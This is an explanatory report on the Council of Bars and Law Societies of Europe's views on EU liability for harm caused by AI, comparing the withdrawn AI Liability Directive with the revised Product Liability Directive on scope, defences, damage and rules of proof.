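# The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) on the AI Liability Directive and the revised Product Liability Directive

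## What did the Commission propose in 2022, and what has the CCBE said about AI liability?

The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) represents national bars and law societies, the professional bodies of lawyers, in their dealings with European Union institutions. In 2020 and 2021 it told the European Commission how the law should treat harm caused by artificial intelligence. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on the subject, a directive being a set of rules that each member state must write into its own law. The AI Liability Directive (AILD) would have made it easier to prove claims against people whose fault led an AI system to cause damage. The other proposal was to replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes producers liable for harm from defective products. It became law as Directive (EU) 2024/2853, and member states have until 9 December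 2026 to adopt national rules. The Commission formally withdrew the AILD in October 2025, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's record of the file.

### Routes to compensation

If a delivery robot swerves on a pavement for no apparent reason and breaks a pedestrian's leg, hospital records prove the injury. It is much harder to show what went wrong inside the robot and whether anyone is to blame, because the robot learned to steer from data and only its maker can open the logs and software.

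The Commission's 2021 consultation on liability rules set out the legal routes open to an injured pedestrian, and the CCBE's reply (2021) reproduces the questionnaire. The most general route is fault-based liability under national law. The pedestrian may sue the maker or the shop that sent the robot out, but must prove that the defendant was negligent or intended harm, and that this fault caused the injury. If the robot keeps learning while in use, it may cause an injury without anyone having been careless.

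Strict product liability removes the need to prove fault. Under the 1985 directive, the pedestrian had to prove a defect in the robot, damage, and a causal link between the two, and the producer then had to pay. The directive covered death, personal injury and damage of more than €500 to goods for private use. Claimants had three years to sue after learning of the damage, and the producer's liability ended ten years after the product went on the market. A producer could also avoid liability by proving that the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The Commission's 2018 evaluation found that the directive worked well in general but was poorly suited to digital products. Difficulty proving the defect or its link to the damage accounted for 53% of rejected claims. That figure covers all kinds of products, including many that an expert can take apart and inspect.

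Member states also have their own strict-liability regimes for activities they consider especially risky, such as driving or construction work. The person who runs the activity pays for harm even if nobody was at fault, usually on the reasoning that whoever profits from exposing the public to a risk should bear its cost. A given country's regime may not cover a pavement robot, and the Commission called the position of AI under these regimes uncertain. EU data protection law also gives a right to compensation, but only against those who break its rules on personal data, so it would not cover a broken leg.

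### The two proposals of September 2022

The AILD dealt with fault-based claims. Despite its name, it created no new ground of liability, as the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2023) pointed out. National law would still determine what counts as fault and what harm deserves compensation, and the directive would add rules on evidence and presumptions to help claimants prove their case. It covered damage caused by an AI system's output or by its failure to produce one, and claims could be brought against anyone whose fault caused the damage, whether the system's developer or a business using it. Companies and organisations could claim as well as individuals, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. The EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society groups (EESC) welcomed the proposal in its opinion, *Artificial intelligence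 liability directive*, because it would improve the rights of people who had suffered any damage that national law recognises. The committee also backed minimum harmonisation, under which the directive sets a floor and member states may protect claimants better.

The 2022 PLD proposal, COM(2022) 495, was to repeal the 1985 directive and modernise the strict liability of manufacturers, because the ways in which companies make, distribute and operate products had changed since the 1980s (European Sources Online, *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective product*, 2022). The right to claim stayed with natural persons, as under the 1985 directive (Harta and Mazzone, *Product Liability*). The European Commission's (2022) text placed liability first on the manufacturer of the product or of a defective component. For goods from outside the EU, it added the importer and the manufacturer's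 authorised representative, and after them the company that stores and ships the goods. Distributors and some online platforms could also be liable, chiefly where the claimant could find nobody further up the supply chain. The proposal also extended compensable harm to the loss or corruption of data, unless the victim used the data only for work.

In the robot case, the pedestrian could have claimed against the maker under the product rules, without proving fault, and against the shop under national fault law, helped by the AILD's rules on evidence. A company whose parked van the robot had dented could have brought only a fault-based claim. Neither proposal made operators of dangerous AI systems strictly liable across the EU, although the 2021 questionnaire had included a question on such liability.

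### The CCBE and its interest in the subject

The CCBE represents the bars and law societies of 46 countries, some of them outside the EU, and through them more than a million lawyers (CCBE, 2026). It has no vote on EU law. The EESC's *Contribution for the Rule of Law Report 2022* describes it as a consultative and intermediary body on cross-border matters, among its members and between them and the EU institutions.

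The CCBE's specialist committees work on a subject, and representatives of the member bars then adopt a paper, often in the Standing Committee. At a meeting in Vienna on 16 February 2023, for example, the Standing Committee adopted papers on the rule of law, money laundering and migration (CCBE newsletter, 2023). The rule of law paper drew on reports from the national bars of 26 EU member states. Adopting a paper does not bind member bars to take the same position nationally.

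Lawyers have several, sometimes conflicting, interests in AI liability. They represent injured people as well as manufacturers and insurers, so an association of lawyers has less reason than a consumer group or an industry lobby to favour one side. They also keep clients' secrets. In a speech in February 2023, the CCBE's president, Panagiotis Perakis, argued that professional secrecy protects clients and should not give way in the name of transparency. He was not speaking about AI, but the same concern arises when a court orders a party to hand over technical files.

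Lawyers also use AI themselves, and a firm that relies on a faulty tool may be sued. In *Considerations on the Legal Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, the CCBE (2020) described lawyers' "dual role" as participants in the justice system and providers of legal services. It also described tools for searching case law, reviewing contracts, sorting evidence and drafting documents, and reminded lawyers who use them of their duties of competence and confidentiality.

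### What the CCBE published in 2020 and 2021

The *Considerations* came out in March 2020, according to Wahl's *CCBE Position Paper on AI* (2020). Liability has one short chapter, alongside others on human rights, the courts, criminal justice and legal practice. The stated purpose was to prepare member bars for the coming consultations by explaining the problems "instead of providing prescriptive recommendations". The liability chapter relies heavily on a report that a Commission expert group published in December 2019.

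The CCBE's main argument is that when a system learns and decides for itself, it is hard to tell whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, which courts commonly ask. Such a system can cause damage through a software error, but it can also do so without any identifiable malfunction, in which case there may be neither fault nor defect in the ordinary sense. The CCBE noted that the 1985 directive could already cover some of these cases, because it defined a defect by the safety people may expect rather than by a specific breakdown.

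The chapter then discusses whom the victim should sue. Many people contribute to an AI system, perhaps in several countries, and some may not know that their work ended up in it. The CCBE welcomed the expert group's idea of the "operator", the person who controls the risk of running the system and benefits from running it. The group split this role in two. In the robot case, the frontend operator would be the shop that decides to use the machine, and the backend operator would be the company that keeps updating and supporting it remotely. Both would have duties of care and be liable for breaching them.

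In March 2020, the CCBE said the most reasonable course "might be" to let strict and fault-based liability exist side by side for the time being, with new defences and exceptions to strict liability. It ended the chapter by rejecting any single solution for all AI systems.

Three months later, on 5 June 2020, the CCBE (2020) responded to the consultation on the Commission's White Paper on AI, a policy paper that set out options for regulation. The response takes much of its reasoning and some of its wording from the *Considerations*, but its tone is firmer, and in it the CCBE makes requests of the legislator. It is the CCBE's fullest statement on AI liability. The CCBE calls for EU-level rules on compensation, on who is liable and on the burden of proof, because national rules would otherwise diverge. It prefers a separate law for AI to an amended Product Liability Directive.

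The change is clearest in the reply's position on defences. In March the CCBE wrote that the defences in product liability law "should then be reconsidered". In June it wanted two of them rejected for AI: the defence that the defect did not exist when the product went on the market, and the defence that science could not yet have discovered it. It agreed with the expert group that a producer who still controls a system's updates should be liable for defects that appear later. The maker of a robot that receives new software every month, for example, would not then be able to avoid liability by arguing that the defect was absent when the robot was first sold.

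In its June reply, the CCBE also argued that every injured party, whether a person or a company, should have a right to compensation, including those who use AI in their business. Victims should be able to recover for the destruction of their data. Liability should extend to unforeseeable harm, as long as the use of the AI was reasonable and the victim could show that it caused the damage. The CCBE took no side on compulsory insurance. It said insurance would help victims but might discourage innovation, and that it is unclear who should buy the policy when many people have contributed to one system. The reply does not repeat the earlier sentence about keeping strict and fault-based liability side by side, and leaves that choice to the legislator.

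The CCBE said that its answers in this document dealt mainly with the rule of law, the administration of justice and fundamental rights, with liability as an addition. It also objected to the questionnaire, saying that the leading questions and closed lists of answers made a meaningful opinion impossible. Its written text is therefore a better guide to its views than the boxes it ticked.

The CCBE's next paper on AI, dated 8 October 2021, responded to the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed on 21 April that year (CCBE, 2021). The AI Act is a regulation meant to prevent harm by placing duties on those who supply and use AI systems, whereas liability law applies after harm has occurred. The two are closely linked because a breach of a safety duty can become evidence of fault, and *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2022) calls the liability proposals and the AI Act "inherently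 intertwined".

The CCBE answered the Commission's consultation on adapting liability rules to the digital age and AI on 23 December 2021, according to its *Position Papers*. This was its last statement on the subject before the proposals. The questionnaire had dozens of multiple-choice questions, and the CCBE added a few written comments. One comment shows that "no legislative change" was its least preferred option for the 1985 directive. In another, it named the seller as the person to sue when a defective product comes through an online marketplace and no producer or importer is based in the EU. The CCBE also said the law should forbid contract clauses that exclude or limit liability for AI damage in advance when the victim is a consumer, but allow them between businesses. It suggested that courts should decide when a defendant must disclose confidential technical information.

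### After September 2022

There is no known CCBE comment on either of the 2022 texts. The CCBE's *Position Papers* for the months after their publication include one on the Data Act and one on the proposed regulation against child sexual abuse, both dated 25 November 2022, but nothing on liability for AI or for products. The CCBE also listed nothing on the two texts in the following year, up to March 2024, and its list from July 2024 to October 2025 has no paper on the AILD or its withdrawal. The CCBE may still have commented through the Commission's online feedback portal or in meetings, which these lists would not necessarily show. It was still working on AI in September 2025, when it answered a consultation on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. All its known statements on AI liability predate the 2022 proposals, so they cannot be taken as its view of them.

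Other lawyers' organisations did comment, and their opinions are easy to mistake for the CCBE's. The Bar of Ireland addressed the Irish government in its *Submission to Department of Enterprise, Trade, Employment re AI Liability Directive*. PEOPIL, a European association of personal injury lawyers, covered both proposals in *Personal Injury Litigation in the Digital Age* (2024), which focuses on protecting victims.

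## Did the CCBE want software treated as a product, and AI given its own liability law?

The CCBE asked for a separate liability law for AI in June 2020. It has no known written position on whether software in general should count as a product, although the law it wanted would have covered AI programs sold on their own. Both questions arose because the 1985 directive was written when most goods were physical and did not change after leaving the factory.

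### Why "product" and "defect" fitted AI badly

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable, a legal term for things other than land and buildings, and added electricity. A program built into a washing machine raised little difficulty, since the buyer received both as one thing. But a downloaded program has no physical form, and lawyers disagreed about whether it was a movable. The inclusion of electricity showed that an intangible thing could be a product, but it also suggested that intangible things counted only if the directive named them.

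In June 2021 the EU Court of Justice decided *Krone*, a case that made matters harder for people injured by software. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was not part of the physical paper. A program that reads medical scans can also cause harm through information, when a doctor acts on a wrong result.

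The Commission's consultation later that year listed eleven kinds of digital item and asked whether consumers should have a claim under the directive if a defect in one caused physical harm or property damage. The items included downloaded software, updates, a cloud service that runs a thermostat, the training data for a driverless vehicle, and programs that only give advice. The CCBE (2021) replied by ticking boxes. The Spanish translation on the website of Spain's national bar omits the ticks for this question and for those on updates, damage, the development-risk defence and insurance, so the CCBE's choices are known only where it added a comment.

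The term "defect" raised a different difficulty. Under the 1985 directive, a product was defective if it did not provide the safety that a person was entitled to expect in all the circumstances. A court can compare a ladder with a cracked rung to sound ladders from the same factory, but it cannot make that kind of comparison for the scan-reading program that the CCBE used as an example in June 2020. If the program misses one tumour in twenty and a typical radiologist misses one in ten, a court might find it as safe as anyone could expect, even though a patient whose tumour it missed has suffered harm.

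The circumstances also included the time when the producer put the product into circulation. A delivery robot that learned to take unsafe shortcuts over six months on the street may have been safe on the day of sale. If a later update caused the fault, the injured person had to argue that the update was itself a product or that the weakness had been there from the start.

In June 2020 the CCBE concluded that the notions of product, fault and defect would need important changes whichever model of liability the EU chose. It suggested that liability for an AI system's actions need not depend on a defect in the traditional sense. Taken literally, this would make the producer of a scan-reading program pay for every missed tumour, including those a radiologist would also have missed. The producer might then withhold a program that saves lives overall. The CCBE asked the Commission to study suitable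 defences, but did not otherwise say how the law should separate errors that deserve compensation from errors nobody could avoid.

The new PLD still requires a defect but adjusts the test for one. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and the directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. This addresses much of the CCBE's worry about unforeseeable systems, but it does not settle the case of the missed tumour, where the program did roughly what its makers and users knew it would do.

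### Whether AI needed its own law

In a June 2020 paper, the CCBE supported a separate law for AI mainly to protect the 1985 directive, which it considered effective for traditional products. It argued that adding measures for AI to the directive would inevitably harm research and development on those products. AI products already covered by the directive would move into the new law. The CCBE also objected to treating AI, connected devices and other digital technologies the same way in law when they are technically different.

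A separate law could have set more radical rules for AI without changing those for ordinary products. It could have removed defences, let companies claim and made producers pay even without a defect. But it would have had to define which systems counted as AI, and the CCBE's own work shows how hard that is. The CCBE wanted the new law to define AI thoroughly, yet three months earlier, in the *Considerations*, it had called the term "so broad and imprecise as to be of limited utility" in analysing legal issues. For the purposes of that paper, it counted only systems that learn.

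One example in the *Considerations* is an automatic door that malfunctions and closes on someone walking through. With a separate AI law, the injured person would sue under the 1985 directive if the door followed fixed rules, and under the AI law if it had learned from how people moved through the building. The injury is the same in both cases, and the victim may have no way to know which kind of door it was.

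Products that combine AI with ordinary parts would cause more disputes. A self-driving car, another of the CCBE's examples, has AI-controlled steering and ordinary brakes, and after a crash the owner may not know which failed. The owner would have to plead both laws, and if the manufacturer had a defence under only one of them, the parties would first argue over which applied. Legislators could avoid this by applying the AI law to the whole car, but an ordinary brake failure would then follow different rules in a self-driving car than in an older model with the same brakes.

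The concern about research on other products is also weaker than it looks, because a general law can contain provisions that matter only for AI. The new PLD's reference to continued learning, for example, does not affect ordinary products such as kettles. The directive did change the law for those products in other ways, such as by abolishing the €500 threshold for property damage, but the Commission's evaluation had criticised that threshold as an obstacle for consumers generally. Amending the PLD was therefore probably the better choice for claims against manufacturers. A separate law would have been more useful for claims against operators, such as a shop that sends out a delivery robot, because product liability law does not normally cover them.

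In December 2021, the CCBE twice ranked "no legislative change" last, once on adapting the 1985 directive to the digital economy and once on making compensation easier to obtain. The two alternatives on the digital economy were to cover products that incorporate digital content, or to make the producers of separately sold digital content strictly liable as well. The CCBE did not say in its comment which of these it preferred. By then, it preferred amending the 1985 directive to leaving it unchanged. This does not prove that it had given up on a separate law for AI, because the Commission did not offer the option of moving AI products out of the directive.

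The Commission's 2022 proposals put AI systems under the general product rules and left the AILD to deal with evidence in fault-based claims, so the AILD was not the separate law that the CCBE had described in 2020. According to the CCBE's *Annual Report* for 2022, its European Private Law Committee analysed both proposals. The committee's chair, Pedro Portellano Díez, also became an adviser to a project on product liability reform at the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model rules. The CCBE published no paper on the proposals' scope. *European Law Institute's ELI Provides Feedback on the European Commission’s Proposal (2022)* welcomed developments in the product proposal and suggested changes, but those are the institute's views and not the CCBE's.

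### Embedded software or all software

De Luca (2023), in *New Product Liability Directive*, explained to members of the European Parliament that the 2022 PLD proposal treated software, including AI systems, as a product. The new PLD does the same, whether the software is stored on a device, downloaded or run in the cloud. A digital service that a product needs to work, such as traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component. The directive still doesn't cover information, so the publisher of an e-book with a wrong dosage is not liable under it, while the developer of a defective program that calculates the wrong dose can be.

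Business groups had opposed much of this from the start. AmCham EU's *Civil liability* (2022), written for American companies in Europe, argued that liability for AI required neither changes to the 1985 directive nor a new instrument. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, warned in December 2021 that overbroad and inflexible rules might hamper the development of AI. BusinessEurope, the confederation of national employers' federations, partly changed its position. Its *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and artificial intelligence* (2022) held that physical products should remain the basis of the directive and that guidance could clarify the position of embedded software. Fifteen months later, its *Product liability and AI liability directives* (2023) accepted extending the directive to embedded software but no further, and wanted strict liability for AI software to apply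 only to high-risk AI systems.

There is a reasonable case for limiting product liability to embedded software. A program cannot physically injure anyone on its own. When software causes a machine to injure someone, the machine's manufacturer is already liable, has chosen the software and can insure the whole product. The developer of a general-purpose program may be a small firm that cannot control where customers install it or estimate the injuries that might result.

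Under BusinessEurope's rule, a patient's product claim would depend on how the software was delivered. The patient could sue the scanner's manufacturer if the scan-reading software came installed in the scanner, but would have no product claim against anyone if the hospital downloaded it onto an ordinary computer, because the computer itself would have no defect. The rule would also give manufacturers a reason to sell hardware and software separately. The CCBE did not make these arguments against BusinessEurope, but in June 2020 it had pointed out that AI systems increasingly run on general-purpose computers as well as inside complex products. It had also called sorting AI into high and low risk by abstract criteria too simplistic, which is a problem for a rule that would make strict liability depend on that label.

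Members of the European Parliament were divided along similar lines. In May 2023 Eugen Jurzyca proposed to exclude open-source, standalone and "new innovative software", according to Parltrack's *Activities of Eugen JURZYCA related to 2022/0302(COD)*. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques wanted strict liability for all software, including standalone software, however it was supplied (Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2022/0302(COD)*). The final text is close to Leitão-Marques's position, with one exception.

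That exception covers free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The 2022 proposal mentioned it only in the preamble, and the new PLD moved it into the binding articles. A volunteer who publishes code is not liable for what others build with it, but a company that puts the code in a robot is liable for any defect the code causes. Software supplied in return for personal data is commercial unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

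### Updates and the development-risk defence

In June 2020 the CCBE opposed two defences for producers of AI: the absence of a defect at the time of sale, and the development-risk defence, which relies on the limits of scientific knowledge. It opposed both because a producer may still control the system's updates.

Such control is a strong argument against the first defence, so the new PLD removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer is not responsible if the owner fails to install an update it supplied. If continued learning substantially changes a product, the law treats the product as newly marketed at the time of the change.

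Control over updates is a weaker argument against the development-risk defence, because a manufacturer can fully control a system and still face a danger that nobody knows about. The Commission's 2021 consultation gave two better reasons, that technology changes quickly and that some products adapt while in use. It is doubtful, though, that the producer of a learning system could invoke the defence after every accident by arguing that the system's behaviour was unforeseeable. The Court of Justice held in 1997, in a case against the United Kingdom, that the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the particular producer knew. A producer may be unable to predict a given error, but it is common knowledge that learning systems make unexpected ones.

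The 2022 PLD proposal kept the development-risk defence for all products, including AI, but extended the relevant period to the time the product stayed under the manufacturer's control. It would also have ended member states' freedom to exclude the defence, which Finland and Luxembourg had used. The new PLD partly restored that freedom. States may keep existing exclusions, and may introduce new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies them.

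### Damage, insurance and contract clauses

The CCBE's June 2020 paper asked for compensation for the destruction of data as well as for physical and material harm. The new PLD covers data and medically recognised psychological harm, but it covers less data than the 2022 proposal, which excluded only data used exclusively for work. The final text excludes any data used for professional purposes. A self-employed plumber who lost a contact list containing both friends and customers would probably have had a claim under the proposal but would have none now. BusinessEurope had wanted the directive to cover only material damage.

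Neither the CCBE's list nor the directive treats discrimination as damage in its own right. The omission stands out in the CCBE's paper because its chapter on human rights warns about employers who use AI to screen job applicants. An applicant rejected by a biased program may have a claim under equality or data protection law, but the new PLD provides no claim for the discrimination itself.

The CCBE was still undecided on compulsory insurance in June 2020. It mentioned that a requirement could chill innovation and cause unwanted interference in relations between businesses, and that risk differs greatly between sectors. In 2021 the Commission asked about compulsory insurance only for AI that could seriously injure the public and was not already subject to a duty to insure, as cars are. This would have met part of the CCBE's concern about differing risks, but would not have answered its question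 of which contributor should buy the policy. Neither 2022 proposal made insurance compulsory, though the AILD would have required the Commission to review the need for it later.

The CCBE wanted a ban on clauses that exclude or limit liability towards consumers, but not on such clauses between businesses. It explained in December 2021 that it strongly supported both consumer protection and freedom of contract between companies. This fits its 2020 view that companies should be able to claim, provided they can waive that right by contract. The position is less suitable for a small firm that buys an AI system on a large supplier's standard terms and cannot negotiate. The Commission had offered a middle option, limiting the ban to certain harms, such as personal injury, or to gross negligence and intent, but the CCBE's comment makes no such distinction.

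Like the 1985 directive, the new PLD forbids clauses that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, including someone hurt at work rather than as a consumer. It leaves room for agreements between businesses. For example, a robot manufacturer that has compensated a victim can normally recover the money from the supplier of the faulty software, but the two may agree in advance to waive this right if the supplier is a small or micro-enterprise.

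## Who should have to prove what, and who should see the evidence?

The party with the burden of proof loses on any point that neither side can prove. That party is normally the person claiming compensation. Suppose a hospital patient with kidney disease wears an insulin pump that measures her blood sugar and uses AI to set each dose. One night the pump gives her too much insulin, her blood sugar collapses and she suffers brain damage. The pump's display shows the dose, and hospital records show the injury. But if the maker trained the pump's AI on data from too few people with kidney disease, the evidence of that will be only in the maker's files.

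The law can help the patient by letting a court order disclosure of evidence, which requires the maker to hand over relevant files. It can also create a rebuttable presumption, under which the court takes a further fact as true once she has proved certain facts, unless the maker disproves it. A reversed burden goes further by requiring the maker to disprove the point from the start. The difference matters most when neither side has evidence about the training data. The maker then loses on that point under a reversed burden, but under a presumption the patient loses unless she can first prove the facts that trigger it.

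### What the CCBE said about proof

In the *Considerations*, dated 20 February 2020 and published that March, the CCBE wrote that victims should get help when some element of liability is disproportionately difficult to prove. It thought reversing the burden of proof might be appropriate in some cases, such as when a system kept no log of its operation or the victim could not get reasonable access to the log. In both situations, the company controlled the missing information. If several people built a system together and the victim cannot tell whose part caused the damage, the CCBE wanted the rules on proof to allow all of them to be held jointly responsible, with each free to claim from the others afterwards.

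In its June 2020 reply, the CCBE called for EU-level rules on the burden of proof and listed reversing that burden in certain situations among the issues for the Commission to consider. It agreed that record-keeping should be compulsory. In its chapter on human rights, it also accepted that opening AI systems to outside scrutiny would require some proportionate interference with trade secrets.

In its 2021 questionnaire, the Commission asked whether a defendant should have to give the injured party the technical information needed to prove a claim, such as log data, and whether, if the defendant refused, courts should infer that the conditions the information was needed to prove had been met. The CCBE answered both questions in one comment on 23 December 2021. It agreed that technical information could be important or even crucial to a claim, but pointed out that it is confidential and suggested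 that the court decide what disclosure was necessary.

Under that approach, a judge would weigh each request, and the defendant would have no automatic duty to disclose. The comment does not address what should happen if the defendant defies the judge. In February 2020, the CCBE was open to reversing the burden of proof if access was refused, and in December 2021 it neither repeated nor withdrew that view.

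### How the AILD would have opened the files

Article 3 of the AILD applied only to high-risk AI systems, which face stricter duties under the AI Act. The insulin pump would normally count as high-risk because EU law requires an independent body to assess such a device before sale. The Commission explained in its proposal that the AI Act already made companies keep records on high-risk systems but gave injured people no right to see them. The Commission did not want to push the makers of less risky systems into documenting as much.

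The patient could have used Article 3 before suing anyone. She would first have had to ask the maker or the hospital for the evidence. If they refused, she could have asked a court to order them to disclose relevant evidence they held about that particular pump. She would have needed enough facts to make a claim plausible, such as the dose on the display and a doctor's report ruling out other causes. Early access was meant to help people find the right defendant and drop hopeless claims before spending money on them.

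Once she had sued the maker, she could also have sought evidence from the hospital without suing the hospital, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the maker. The court could have ordered a party to preserve evidence.

This procedure would have been new in some countries. Belgium objected that its law had neither preliminary evidence of this kind nor the concept of a potential claimant (Council of the European Union, 2024). Irish courts, by contrast, already order parties to produce documents. The Bar of Ireland's January 2023 submission discussed disclosure separately from the presumption of a causal link, and at greater length.

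The court could order disclosure only of evidence that was necessary and proportionate. For the pump, that might mean only the part of the training records that covers kidney disease. A trade secret did not block disclosure, but the judge had to weigh the maker's interest in secrecy and could limit who read the documents or attended the hearing. The maker also had to be able to challenge the order.

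Eurochambres' *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023), written for Europe's chambers of commerce, asked for explicit protection of other sensitive information, such as security and access controls. But Article 3 already required courts to consider confidential information in general, with national security only as an example, so a judge could have protected a pump's access codes without a change to the text.

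If the maker was the defendant and ignored the order, the court had to presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the maker could rebut that presumption. The presumption did not apply when the maker refused the patient's first private request, or when a hospital she was not suing disobeyed an order.

Article 3 penalised defendants only for withholding evidence they actually had, so a maker that never kept logs would have escaped the penalty. A failure to keep logs was one of the two cases in which the CCBE had thought in February 2020 that a reversed burden of proof might be appropriate.

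### The link between fault and output

Suppose the files show that the maker used poor training data. The patient must still prove that this failure caused the dose she received, and perhaps nobody can trace that dose back through the software to the data. Article 4 therefore required the court to presume the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output if three conditions were met.

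The claimant first had to prove fault, meaning the breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. Against the provider of a high-risk system, the proposal accepted only five kinds of breach of the AI Act: poor data, too little transparency, inadequate human oversight, insufficient accuracy or security, and failure to correct or recall a faulty system immediately. Breach of the duty to keep logs was not among them. If the provider had disobeyed a disclosure order, the claimant could rely on the presumption under Article 3 instead of proving fault herself.

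The fault also had to be reasonably likely to have influenced the output. A shortage of data on kidney disease would probably meet this condition, because the patient has that disease, but a shortage of data on children or a failure to file paperwork with an authority would not.

Finally, she had to prove that the output caused the damage. Article 4 did not help her with this. If the maker argued that a stroke had caused the brain damage, she would need medical evidence that the overdose had caused it.

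If she met all three conditions, the maker could still rebut the presumption, perhaps by retraining the software on better data and showing that it would have chosen the same dose. For high-risk systems, the presumption also did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other AI systems, it applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. It applied to someone using AI privately only if they had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had failed to set those conditions when required and able to do so.

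A claim against the hospital would have depended on what its staff did wrong. If a nurse skipped a sensor calibration that the instructions required, the court could have presumed that this caused the wrong dose. If the nurse ignored an alarm after the overdose, the presumption would not have helped the patient, because the pump had already produced its output. The patient would have had to prove under ordinary national law that a quicker response would have prevented the injury.

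Eurochambres also complained that Article 4 was unclear about fault. In many national laws, whether conduct was unlawful and whether the defendant was to blame for it are separate questions. If a maker broke a data rule despite taking reasonable care, it was uncertain whether a court in such a country could still find fault.

The AILD had a larger gap where people act on AI advice. If the pump had only suggested a dose and a doctor had considered and approved it, the directive would not have applied. The Commission reasoned that one could trace the damage to the doctor's decision, so proof was no harder than in a case without AI. That is convincing for a claim against the doctor, but in a claim against the maker the patient would still have to explain why the software gave bad advice, with no presumption to help her.

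The same gap affected job applicants. According to a guide to the two proposals by EUbusiness, an EU news service, the AILD covered harm from discrimination where national law recognised it. An applicant rejected automatically by software could have used the directive, but one rejected by a recruiter who had weighed the software's score probably could not. Neither can use the new PLD, but EU equality law offers some help, because once an applicant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none.

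### Proof under the new PLD

The patient has a stronger claim against the maker under the new PLD because she has to prove only the defect, the damage and the link between them, not that anyone was careless.

Article 9 of the new PLD entitles a claimant to disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. It covers all products, not only high-risk AI. But it applies only to evidence held by the defendant and leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law. The limits on disclosure are similar to those in the AILD. The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

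The 2022 PLD proposal gave this right only to claimants. The final directive extends it to defendants who show that they need evidence to counter a claim, so the pump's maker could ask for the patient's glucose readings. The final text also lets a court require evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. According to the preamble, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds.

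Under Article 10, a court presumes that the pump was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the patient shows that the pump did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The preamble applies the second condition to products that lack legally required logging functions, so a maker gains less from keeping no records than it would have under the AILD.

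A further presumption covers obvious malfunctions in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. A pump that delivers ten times the normal dose has obviously malfunctioned, but the malfunction is much less obvious if the dose is only 30% too high and would have suited another patient.

Once the patient has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. A sharp fall in blood sugar is typical of a pump that delivers too much insulin, so this step should be easy for her.

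The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely and proving it remains excessively difficult despite disclosure. She must argue that proof is too difficult, but she does not have to explain how the AI works. The maker may dispute the difficulty and rebut the presumption. The claimant might show that a defect is likely with reports of similar overdoses in other patients with kidney disease. This lower standard helps her a great deal in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced of a fact before accepting it.

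The 2022 proposal allowed this presumption only if the claimant also showed that the product had contributed to the damage. The final text removed that condition but requires courts to consider disclosure first, so a claimant who has not asked for the files will find it harder to argue that proof is impossible.

Her claim can still fail. If the pump is as safe as people are entitled to expect and this was one of its rare errors, the maker can rebut a presumption of defect. She also cannot normally use the directive against the hospital, because it did not make or sell the pump.

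### Whether the rules presume guilt

BusinessEurope argued in April 2023 that both proposals' rules on proof amounted in practice to "guilty until proven innocent". It saw too little evidence to justify easing the claimant's burden of proof and warned against "fishing expeditions", in which a claimant demands files in the hope of finding something to sue over.

The complaint about guilt applies poorly to the AILD. The patient had to prove the maker's fault unless the maker had defied a court order, and she always had to prove that the overdose injured her. The Commission called rebuttable presumptions the least interventionist tool available. In its proposal, it rejected a reversed burden of proof because the greater risk of liability might hamper innovation and reduce the use of AI. The AILD did let member states keep reversed burdens already in their national law.

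BusinessEurope has a better case against the new PLD's rule on excessive difficulty, which lets a court presume both the defect and the causal link from evidence that each is likely. The maker must then prove that its pump was safe or did not cause the harm, which may be hard if its own engineers cannot explain the dose. This comes close to reversing the burden of proof. Still, the patient must first show that a defect and a causal link are likely, and the maker is better placed than she is to test the pump.

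BusinessEurope was partly right about the evidence too. The Commission received 233 responses to its consultation, and most agreed that proof was a problem. But respondents were giving opinions about AI cases, and the consultation did not count failed claims. The Commission itself said that the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely on the market. It had to choose between acting on difficulties it expected and waiting for people to lose claims they should have won.

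The fear of fishing expeditions had less basis. Either text should have led a court to refuse a claimant who asked for all of a maker's training data without a plausible account of what had gone wrong.

Consumer and victims' groups had different priorities. Before the Commission published its proposals, BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asked for a lighter burden of proof and compensation for all harm in its *Response to public consultation on PLD and civil liability for AI* (2022). PEOPIL works for full and fair protection of injured people across borders.

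### Trade secrets and legal advice

A confidentiality order protecting the pump's design may allow only the patient's lawyer and an expert to read the files, leaving her unable to judge for herself whether to settle. EU law on trade-secret lawsuits guarantees access for at least one person from each party as well as the lawyers. The AILD contained no such guarantee and left the question to national courts.

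The CCBE had not discussed that problem, but when writing about experts and AI tools in court in the *Considerations*, it said that both sides debating everything on which a judge decides is a fundamental principle. It also described the American case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison with the help of a risk-assessment program. Loomis could not test how the program worked because that was a trade secret, and the state's Supreme Court upheld its use. Denying a party access is more serious when prison is at stake, but a patient also needs some way to challenge the maker's account.

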